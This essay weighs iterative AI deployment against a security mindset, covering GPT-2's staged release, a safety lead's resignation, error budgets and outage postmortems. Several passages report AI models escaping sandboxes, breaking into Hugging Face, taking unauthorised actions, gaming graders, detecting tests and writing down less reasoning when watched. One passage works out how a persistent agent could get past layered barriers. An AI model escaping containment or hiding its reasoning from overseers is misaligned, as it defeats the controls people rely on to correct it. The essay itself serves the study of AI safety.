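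An incident in July 2026 supports him. Several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's guardrails made it useless. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The guardrails had hindered the victim of an attack, even though a capable alternative was freely available. Forlini adds that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came close to the best American ones, so the window may be short.

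The argument assumes that defenders will use their access faster than attackers use theirs. Brockman gave a reason to doubt this when he cited the common view that offence is a technology problem and defence is a political one. Attackers can take a tool off the shelf, while defenders have to persuade their executives and avoid breaking their own systems. If so, giving everyone access on the same day helps attackers first. OpenAI's answer is a programme that gives vetted defenders special access. This is sensible, but it is selective release and does little to support releasing the same capabilities to everybody.

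Access alone is not enough either. The interviewer pointed out that OpenAI had announced its defenders' programme in February 2026 but had not used its models to check whether its own sandbox was secure. Brockman replied that the sandbox existed and that earlier models would have found much less. He also said OpenAI had since moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its systems.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

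OpenAI had taken a slower approach to release several years earlier. Its language model GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would not release the trained model because it was worried about malicious uses. It published a much smaller version instead, as an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

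MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI had handled the release, whether or not withholding the model was right, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can only continue sustainably if developers consider how people might misuse what they release.

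The first version had 124 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman et al. (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this staged release left time between versions to weigh risks and benefits.

Outside researchers used the time before the full release to study GPT-2. In a survey by Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

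In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", the approach suited to a world where AGI arrives suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had worked on the release and objected on X. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

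The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI said it withheld the model because it feared misuse, and research between releases informed its later decisions. But MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI revised its stance in May, so the company may not have planned the whole sequence from the start. The first refusal therefore seems to fit OpenAI's later description better than the full nine months do.

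GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI was too cautious. Mowshowitz argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI released the model gradually to test whether it was harmless while there was still time to stop. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a different lesson in 2024. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Clark said it is hard to know when an imagined harm will arrive, at what scale and how severely, which is a problem for anyone who cites that harm to justify acting now. That uncertainty seems a better reason to doubt the 2019 decision than OpenAI's distinction between two kinds of world.

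Brundage was more worried about future releases. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless people had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His criticism is too harsh as a description of the whole statement, in which OpenAI also committed to acting before risks fully materialise. Brundage himself praised most of the document.

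But his worry proved apt about seven weeks later, when OpenAI's testers had an impression of GPT-4o but no numbers to support it, and OpenAI released the update. Its later reforms shifted part of the burden back to those who want to launch.

### Whether a careful lab has to stay ahead

The remaining argument, about competition, is that somebody will build these systems, so careful people should build them first, because a careful lab that falls behind loses its influence over rivals, governments and industry standards. OpenAI made a geopolitical version of this argument in its 2025 statement, warning that authoritarian regimes could pull ahead of democratic ones. In 2023 it also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to have such models, but a lab can study a model without releasing it quickly.

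Moving fast to gain a lead is justified only if the lead changes other companies' behavior enough to make up for the extra pace. If rivals would behave the same way regardless, the careful lab has added another fast competitor.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 provides some evidence that a leading developer can influence others. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a model as large as the full version. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI's example seems to have held for some months, among a fairly small group of researchers. It worked because OpenAI had the best-known model and held it back, so the episode supports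 gaining a lead and then giving it up for the sake of caution.

ChatGPT also influenced others, apparently in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz argues that when a company releases models as soon as they are ready, it encourages everyone else to do the same. A lead gained this way may make rivals less careful.

A lead can also give a company time for safety work, as it perhaps did during the six months before GPT-4's release. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have waited as long with a competitor close behind. In October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, yet its head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by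 the end of the year.

An agreement between developers would influence rivals more directly than a lead does. OpenAI has said it wants the world to be able to take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed, and other calls for a slowdown followed in 2026. Supporters of the competition argument can reply that only leading companies will have much say in such an agreement. That is plausible, but it makes a lead valuable mainly for what a company will give up in exchange for an agreement. OpenAI's Charter, as the company described it in 2023, has a clause of this kind about helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing them in late-stage AGI development.

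## The case for a security mindset

OpenAI's argument for early release assumes that real use will reveal faults while each one still does little harm. People who doubt that this holds for advanced AI have mostly borrowed their alternative from computer security, where an attacker may need only one unnoticed fault.

The best-known account of the security mindset is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding, instead of ants, a card on which the buyer wrote the address where the manufacturer should send them. His friend was surprised that live ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier noticed that he could have them sent to somebody who didn't want them. He reacted similarly to a marking fluid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, since a dishonest person could paint it on a neighbour's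 valuables and call the police.

According to Schneier, engineers ask how to make something work, while security specialists ask how someone could make it fail. He suspected that this way of thinking was harder to teach than cryptography. If he was right, a company can't instill it by sending its engineers on a course, and it matters a good deal whom the company hires and whose objections it listens to.

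### Ordinary paranoia

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with keeping very capable AI under control. In two 2017 dialogues, he argued that even worried engineers usually stop too early. In one of them, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security expert explains that someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one, while someone with a security mindset looks for a design whose safety follows from a few assumptions that other people can check.

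Website password storage illustrates the contrast. An engineer imagines a thief copying the password file, so she encrypts it. The server still has to read the file whenever someone logs in, so it must store the key, and the passwords are safe only if the thief doesn't find the key. She can hide the key, then guard the hiding place, and so on.

A better design stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the server hashes what they typed and compares the results. Because there is no key to steal, the engineer who chose this design removed the assumption that a key would stay secret, and she didn't have to imagine more attacks than the other engineer to do so. The design still assumes mainly that the function is hard to reverse, which specialists have spent years trying to disprove in public,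 and that users choose passwords a thief can't guess.

A list of blocked attacks covers only the attacks its writer thought of. In the other dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the founder of a drone startup expects to deal with security once he has a product. Coral doubts that an expert adviser could fix the problems later, because by then the unsafe assumptions would run through the whole design. She also thinks the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so a project that is far from careful enough gains almost nothing from being slightly more careful.

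OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the description of ordinary paranoia fairly well. After its agents took unauthorised actions during a test that summer, the company changed its safeguards, but in September a model got past the new ones and reached the internet during training. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. The security of a machine with no network connection would rest on fewer assumptions than that of a machine with a carefully filtered one. The deeper kind of security usually makes a system less useful, and here the loss would be large because many training tasks require a model to download software.

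### Chance and search

Those sacrifices are worthwhile because adversaries can find faults that rarely show up by accident. Suppose a sandbox holds for every sequence of commands except one in a billion. If programs inside it run 1,000 random sequences a day, they will take about 2,700 years on average to hit the bad one. An engineer with a launch date would ignore the fault, and for most software that would be the right decision.

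A capable agent that searches long enough for a way out is close to certain to find a hole that would almost never turn up by chance. Even without clues, a program that tries 10,000 sequences a second gets through a billion in about 28 hours. With clues, it needs far fewer attempts. If each failure ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, 30 attempts would be enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Real systems rarely give such neat clues, but a new error message or a partly successful command still narrows the search.

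Reinforcement learning can search for flaws in a grader without anyone intending it, because it strengthens any trick that fools the grader once a model has stumbled on it. Random tests might never have revealed the trick.

AI models already try to escape sandboxes often enough that developers should plan for it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. If runs are independent, a batch of 200 has about a 95% chance of including at least one attempt. Most attempts may fail, and testers may have chosen exercises that tempt a model, but anyone designing a sandbox for thousands of runs should still expect attempts.

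### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, rejected the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a long reply to a podcast interview that he posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. Pope argued that computer security is an unusual field because clever people are constantly trying to break its products, while a neural network in training has no such opponent by default. In his view, the network's goals form during training, so the developer does not start with a hostile mind and then try to contain it. He also thought machine learning so strange that intuitions from security or rocket engineering are a poor guide to it.

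There are good arguments against applying a security mindset to AI. One wrong character can stop a program from running, but researchers have deleted whole layers from some trained networks and lost little accuracy. Crude methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people like, have arguably worked better than a security specialist would have predicted. Someone who demanded proof before trusting such methods would have rejected most of what makes current models usable. The mindset could make AI less safe if it drew researchers towards airtight designs that nobody can build and away from imperfect training methods that help.

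The best reply to Pope is to agree that a model need not be hostile but argue that this matters little, because any process that searches for holes will find them, whatever its motive. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* is useful here because it is sceptical of most talk about dangerous AI. It argues that saying a model is "going rogue" makes as much sense as saying that paint has gone rogue when it won't dry because somebody bought the wrong kind. In its account, developers reward a model for solving a problem, give it enormous computing power, and then find that it solved the problem in a way they hadn't expected. It still concludes that the work is reckless and that society needs some control over it.

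Evidence from after 2023 supports this reply as it applies to the model's surroundings. The OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox was following a contest's instructions about where to submit its work. It did what an attacker would have done, though it was not hostile to OpenAI. Sandboxes, graders and monitors therefore seem to need the same security as a bank's computer system.

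Pope's objection holds up better for what goes on inside the model. Nobody can state a few checkable assumptions that would guarantee good behaviour from a network with billions of weights, so the security mindset gives developers reason to distrust the network but little help in building a better one. This gap matters more as containment gets harder. In the public radio piece *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), Robinson said that once a model is better at leaving sandboxes than people are at building them, people have to rely on its wanting to do the right thing.

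### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson is the most prominent recent insider to argue that OpenAI's trial-and-error method has reached its limit. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026.

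Robinson's essay mainly claims that trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes the sentence most important to the argument, "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable." OpenAI could accept the first point, since it regards small failures as the way to prevent large ones, but it disagrees with Robinson about whether the failures will stay small.

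Headlines made Robinson's conclusion sound more absolute than it was. Asianet Newsable gives the full sentence: "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over." He means a situation in which capabilities grow so quickly that companies can no longer safely rely on learning from mistakes after they happen. He told NPR's Scott Simon that the harms that worry him most, such as a system that people could not shut down, are probably "still a little ways out". He also said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots but became inadequate when agents began to act in the world. His view of chatbots seems generous, given the people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but it means that he rejects iterative deployment only for agents.

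He blames the culture rather than the people in it. In a passage quoted by Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he describes his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but he thinks a company rushing from launch to launch can't reach the necessary level of care, "something much closer to perfection the first time". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing the attitude behind the rush as "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

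Robinson argues that AI companies should draw on the safety expertise of other fields and run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson also argues that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that those systems make safe choices when nobody is watching. This amounts to a pause with no end date, because nobody knows how long the science will take.

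The comparison with aviation and nuclear power partly weakens Robinson's case. Those industries learned about redundancy from disasters that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out, so they too learned partly by trial and error. Robinson could answer that AI companies can adopt these lessons without repeating the disasters. That works for general lessons, such as having a second person check a dangerous action, but not for faults that only AI systems have, which is presumably why he also wants new science.

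Redundancy also protects better against accidents than against an agent searching for a way through. Robinson's example on the radio was a tired aircraft mechanic who checks the wrong box. Suppose three independent barriers each fail one time in a hundred. A random error gets through all three one time in a million. An agent that can keep trying, without starting over each time it fails, needs about a hundred tries at each barrier, or roughly 300 in total. The layers still help if someone is monitoring them and an alarm stops the agent, because 300 attempts provide many chances to detect it.

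Robinson is a good witness to what OpenAI knew and warned about before each launch, because his team wrote the documents that explained its models and their risks to the public. He is a weaker witness on whether engineers could fix the faults in time, since, as Talking Points Memo notes, he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. The publication's writer found him credible partly because he came from outside Silicon Valley and joined the company in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers. Three years later he was no longer sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong.

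In his first interview after leaving OpenAI, Robinson told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that the company kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them, according to a Spanish-language report by Infobae. He described the work inside as frantic and full of adrenaline, and said that so many teams had to coordinate for a launch that it felt almost like a ballet. If his account is accurate, OpenAI informed the public about risks through its safety reports without giving anyone a reason to stop, although its pauses in 2026 show that warnings sometimes did.

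OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Its spokesperson said that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Mint, OpenAI is also working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI has made such pauses, and it has published much of what is known about its own failures. But its claim about capability is hard to reconcile with the incidents Robinson cites, in which models had already got past the safeguards meant to manage them.

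### Adding up small risks

Robinson's argument can be put as arithmetic. If each release carries a probability p of a disaster, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each launch has a 0.5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent launches is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. A team that estimated a 99.5% chance of success would usually go ahead with each launch, even though the series as a whole looks reckless.

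The 0.5% figure is an illustration. Nobody has measured the actual risk, and a record with no disasters isn't enough to measure it. Fifty releases is also a lot for one company. Robinson oversaw reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, and 12 launches at 0.5% each give a total risk of about 6%. But several companies are releasing frontier models, and the public is exposed to their combined risk.

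The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. If the 0.5% reflects doubt about a single question, such as whether a particular training method ever produces a dangerous model, then either many releases go wrong or none do, and the total risk stays much closer to 0.5% than to 22%. Independence is a better assumption for ordinary mistakes, like a misconfigured network, which a tired team can make on any release.

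The formula's most important limitation is that it holds p constant, when the two sides disagree about how p changes. OpenAI expects to learn from each release. If learning cuts the risk by 5% each time, from 0.5% to 0.475% after the first release, the total risk over 50 releases falls to about 9%. If each more capable model instead raises the risk by 5%, the total is about 65%, and the last release alone carries a risk of over 5%. Because this modest difference in trend changes the total roughly sevenfold, both sides have reason to care whether failures are getting worse faster than safeguards are improving. Robinson's claim about scale adds another problem, because even a constant number of failures becomes harder to accept as each does more damage.

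### Why companies find care hard

A company might accept all this and still be unable to act on it, as Raymond Arnold (Raemon on LessWrong) argued in March 2023 in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*. "Carefully bootstrapped alignment" is his name for a plan he attributed to the leading AI companies, which is to use each generation of AI to help work out how to control the next, and to go slowly when the steps become dangerous.

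Arnold worried about the people who would have to carry out the plan. At some point the company would need to stop, perhaps for a long time, while holding a model that could make it a lot of money. Staff who joined to build things would grow restless, and some would leave for a company that was still building. Everyone with access would have to keep following tedious rules whose benefits they never saw. Arnold looked at high-reliability organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, and found that such habits take years to establish in other organisations. A company that starts learning them only once it has a dangerous model is probably starting too late.

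Robinson's account of OpenAI looks like what Arnold feared. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast. His essay, quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, told readers to look deeper than "specific rules or new laws". On the radio he said that government could make redundancy an expectation, so he doesn't seem to think a culture will change by itself.

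However, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These delays cost money, and they go further than one would expect of companies in a race if Arnold were right. But they are short, and no frontier company has yet met his test of stopping for years with a finished and profitable model in hand.

### The companies call for a slower pace

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for more care. In July, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government for regulation that would slow AI development. In September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked AI companies to deliberately slow development of the most capable models. According to 24 Chasa, his three proposals were permanent access for independent evaluators, common standards among developers, and international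 coordination to limit clearly dangerous uses.

Altman agreed in a post on X and said that the subject had dominated OpenAI's discussions for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also supported the idea, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train these models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. Huang was dismissing the concerns, but his point about shutting down labs is close to Robinson's argument that a developer should not run an experiment it cannot run safely.

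President Trump opposed regulation that might slow the industry. At the end of September he met the heads of the largest AI companies, who promised to strengthen their internal controls under a voluntary code with no legal force.

A company can slow down without adopting a security mindset. It can spend the extra weeks blocking the attacks it has thought of, then release the model without a positive argument that it is safe. Independent evaluators come closer, because they can ask for that argument, but they help only if the developer stops when they aren't satisfied. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, published in December 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case in which OpenAI did not stop. Testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that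 someone was reading. They reported that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez wants a slowdown, and this shapes her account, though she credits OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run beforehand. Still, if testers' uncertainty doesn't delay a release, the burden of proof remains with whoever wants to wait.

Paul Christiano proposed a more specific condition in a November interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and had just joined its board, was speaking as a private citizen. He wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. If China stole them, he argued, American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He personally estimated a one-in-three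 chance that, without any slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, though many specialists would think that far too high. His condition appeals to people with a security mindset because outsiders can test it by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal the weights, although a failed attempt would not prove that other attackers would fail too.

Rodriguez attributes the companies' behaviour to competition. While one waits, a rival can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first. She points out that in 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A developer that uses such an exception accepts a weaker argument for the safety of its own system because a competitor released one without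 any such argument.

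## Site reliability engineering and how far it carries over to AI

Many engineers who run large online services prefer to release quickly and limit the damage any one release can do, rather than require proof of safety before each launch. Google developed a set of practices for this and named it site reliability engineering (SRE). The rewritten edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, the main book on the subject, also covers the impact of AI. AI companies run large online services, so at least some of these practices should carry over.

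### Targets and error budgets

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target level of reliability, according to Google's *Implementing SLOs*. A team picks something users notice, such as the share of requests that succeed, and deliberately sets a target below 100%, such as 99.9%. *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Datadog talk by Google engineers, credits Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at Google, with realising that 100% is almost always the wrong target. Users' phones and home networks fail more often than a very good service does, so users hardly notice the last fraction of a percent, which is expensive to provide.

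The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed in a period. Over 30 days, a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure, and a 99.99% target allows about four. While budget is left, developers can release as often as they like. Once they have spent it, new releases stop until the service is back within its target. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company usually sets quarterly availability targets and checks performance weekly or even daily.

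Error budgets largely settle the old quarrel between developers and operations staff that Allspaw and Hammond described at Flickr. Without an agreed number, the balance between speed and testing depends on who negotiates better. An error budget gives operations staff no reason to refuse a release until it runs out, and it gives developers a reason to test, because their own faults can stop their next launch. A team that has been reliable lately can release without arguing for it, but once it has used up its budget it has to wait, however good its arguments are.

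### Canaries, rollback and on-call duty

A canary release limits how many people a bad change affects, so the error budget lasts longer. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists what a team needs for one: a way to send a change to a subset of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgement. Engineers usually compare the canary with a control group that runs the old version at the same time, because traffic varies from hour to hour.

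If a change breaks every request it handles and engineers take 30 minutes to find and remove it, releasing it to everyone uses 30 of the month's 43.2 minutes of allowed downtime. Sending only 1% of traffic to the new version first, as in a canary release, would use 0.3 minutes. The navigation app Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, as Google Cloud reported when introducing a canary tool it had built with Netflix.

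With automatic rollback, the release system restores the old version as soon as the canary does clearly worse. For faults that get past the canary, engineers take turns being on call, reachable at any hour and ready to respond to an alarm within minutes. They try to stop the damage first, often by rolling back before they know the cause. They also have to decide which alarms are serious enough to justify stopping something, a decision that came up before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. After a serious incident, the team writes a postmortem explaining what happened and what will change. AI companies publish some of their postmortems, which are the best evidence of how SRE works for them.

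A canary with no errors proves only so much. If a fault affects a share p of requests, independently of one another, the chance that n canary requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean canary, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

After 3,000 requests without a fault, engineers can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.1%. To rule out a fault that affects one request in 100,000 with the same confidence, they need 300,000 clean requests. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, reported a Google engineer's account of the trade-off between the length of a canary (a trial release to a small share of users), its size and the choice of measurements. A larger or longer canary gives stronger evidence, but it exposes more users to possible faults or delays the release.

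### What happens without staging

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike showed how much damage a change can do when it isn't released in stages. Its software runs on customers' Windows computers with deep access to the system. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a configuration update at 04:09 UTC to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It withdrew the update at 05:27, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

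The technical cause was small. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the most prominent of several shortcomings was that the update used 21 inputs while the software on customers' machines supplied 20. The software therefore tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March.

CrowdStrike already staged its releases of new code. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, new code went through several kinds of automated test and then a staged rollout that began on the company's own machines. Updates like the July one, which tell existing code what to look for, only had to pass an automated checker, because a security company has to respond quickly to new attacks. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected devices first, about 80,000 would have crashed, and the company would have known within minutes because crashed computers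 stop reporting.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that had already crashed and could not stay running long enough to download a correction. People had to repair many of them by hand. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99% of its level before the update until 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the company's changes, including better tests and more stages in the rollout of such updates.

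### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI made a similar mistake five months later while trying to become more reliable. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how OpenAI installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements about other software, across all of its server clusters. OpenAI manages these clusters with a program called Kubernetes, which divides each one into a control plane that handles administration and a data plane that runs the services, including the models.

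The new service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. In most of the large clusters, thousands of machines did this at once and overwhelmed the control plane. The data plane could have kept running for a while, but its services look up each other's addresses through a system that depends on the control plane. When the lookups failed, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the developer API all went down.

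OpenAI had tested the change the day before on a staging cluster, a test copy of the live system, and found no problem because the fault only appeared above a certain cluster size. Engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the new service would use, but not how much work it would create for the control plane. During the rollout, they monitored the services more closely than the clusters. The services looked healthy at first because each machine had saved copies of the addresses that took up to 20 minutes to expire. The change reached every cluster in 29 minutes, so the rollout was nearly complete before the damage was visible.

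Alarms went off at 3:13 pm, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, when customers began having trouble. Full recovery took until 7:38 because engineers needed the control plane to remove the new service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They had to shrink clusters, block some requests and add capacity until they could regain access.

OpenAI's outage lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, from the first customer problems to full recovery. At a 99.9% target, a complete outage of that length would use up six months' error budget, though this one was only partial for some of that time and OpenAI does not give its target. Engineers diagnosed the problem almost instantly, so better alarms alone would have helped little. They mainly lacked a way to undo the change without using the system it had broken. OpenAI promised to build emergency access, phase in all infrastructure changes, and test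 its defences by deliberately releasing bad changes.

Later incidents suggest that OpenAI improved more at undoing faults than at preventing them. On 3 February 2026, a configuration change that had passed staging and internal tests broke logins in production. OpenAI (2026) says it switched off the feature responsible and most regions recovered within 51 minutes, but one took almost three hours because apps kept retrying and added to the load. On 14 July, a change to the routing of web traffic sent too many users to too few servers, and OpenAI (2026) restored service in about 40 minutes by reverting it. On 25 July, according to OpenAI (2026), an incompatible configuration update caused two periods of errors lasting about 50 and 35 minutes. Companies tend to write up their more notable failures, so a few reports are not enough to estimate how often staging caught faults before they reached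 production.

Outside data suggest that AI services in general have not become steadier. The research company Ookla counted days on which US users' reports of problems with a service exceeded ten times their normal volume. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) lists six such days for leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had two. Because the threshold is relative to the normal volume of reports, a service with a quiet baseline or a fast-growing audience reaches it more easily. Even so, the gap between Claude and ChatGPT is large enough that it probably reflects some real difference in reliability.

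### Three bugs that made Claude worse

OpenAI's engineers knew about their outage within minutes because machines reported errors. But a model can get worse while every request appears to succeed, as Claude did in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the model, whose weights had not changed.

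On 5 August, one bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers that the company was preparing for very long inputs, where they got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. After one request went to a wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too, so the bug affected some people much more than others. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one request sent to a wrong server.

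Another bug came from a faulty configuration on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside chips from Nvidia and Amazon. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so someone who asked a question in English might get Thai characters in the answer.

The remaining bug was the hardest to find. To choose each next word, Claude ranks words by probability, and on TPUs it used a shortcut to find the top ones quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem that also happened to hide this one. In August its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause, so they removed the workaround and exposed the bug. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

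Anthropic's usual benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups did not catch the problems in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely moved. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to unreported conversations, which were often the ones they needed. Users had complained since early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the traffic change it had made that day.

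An ordinary error budget would have missed this too, because it counts only failed requests. From its first day, the routing bug alone worsened the answers to eight requests in a thousand, which is eight times the failure rate a 99.9% target allows. But each of those requests still returned an answer, so none would have counted as a failure.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on live systems. Seven months later it had to explain another decline in quality, this time in Claude Code. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, is probably the most instructive incident report of 2026, because the faults got past nearly every check a careful software company would use.

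The most ordinary of the three was a bug in a feature meant to save time and money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff's own use of the product. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning had hidden the symptom, even when staff tested public versions. Finding the cause took over a week.

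Another change was an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no decline. The company ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop.

The longest-lasting change was a deliberate decision, not a bug. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. Because quality is harder to measure than waiting time, a company that manages by its measurements will tend to accept this kind of trade too readily.

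Anthropic's two reports give the following dates. The compiler bug has two end dates because Anthropic removed it from one model at a time.

| Fault | Went live | Fixed or reverted | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (later on some platforms) | 30 days or more |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler bug | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 and 18 days |
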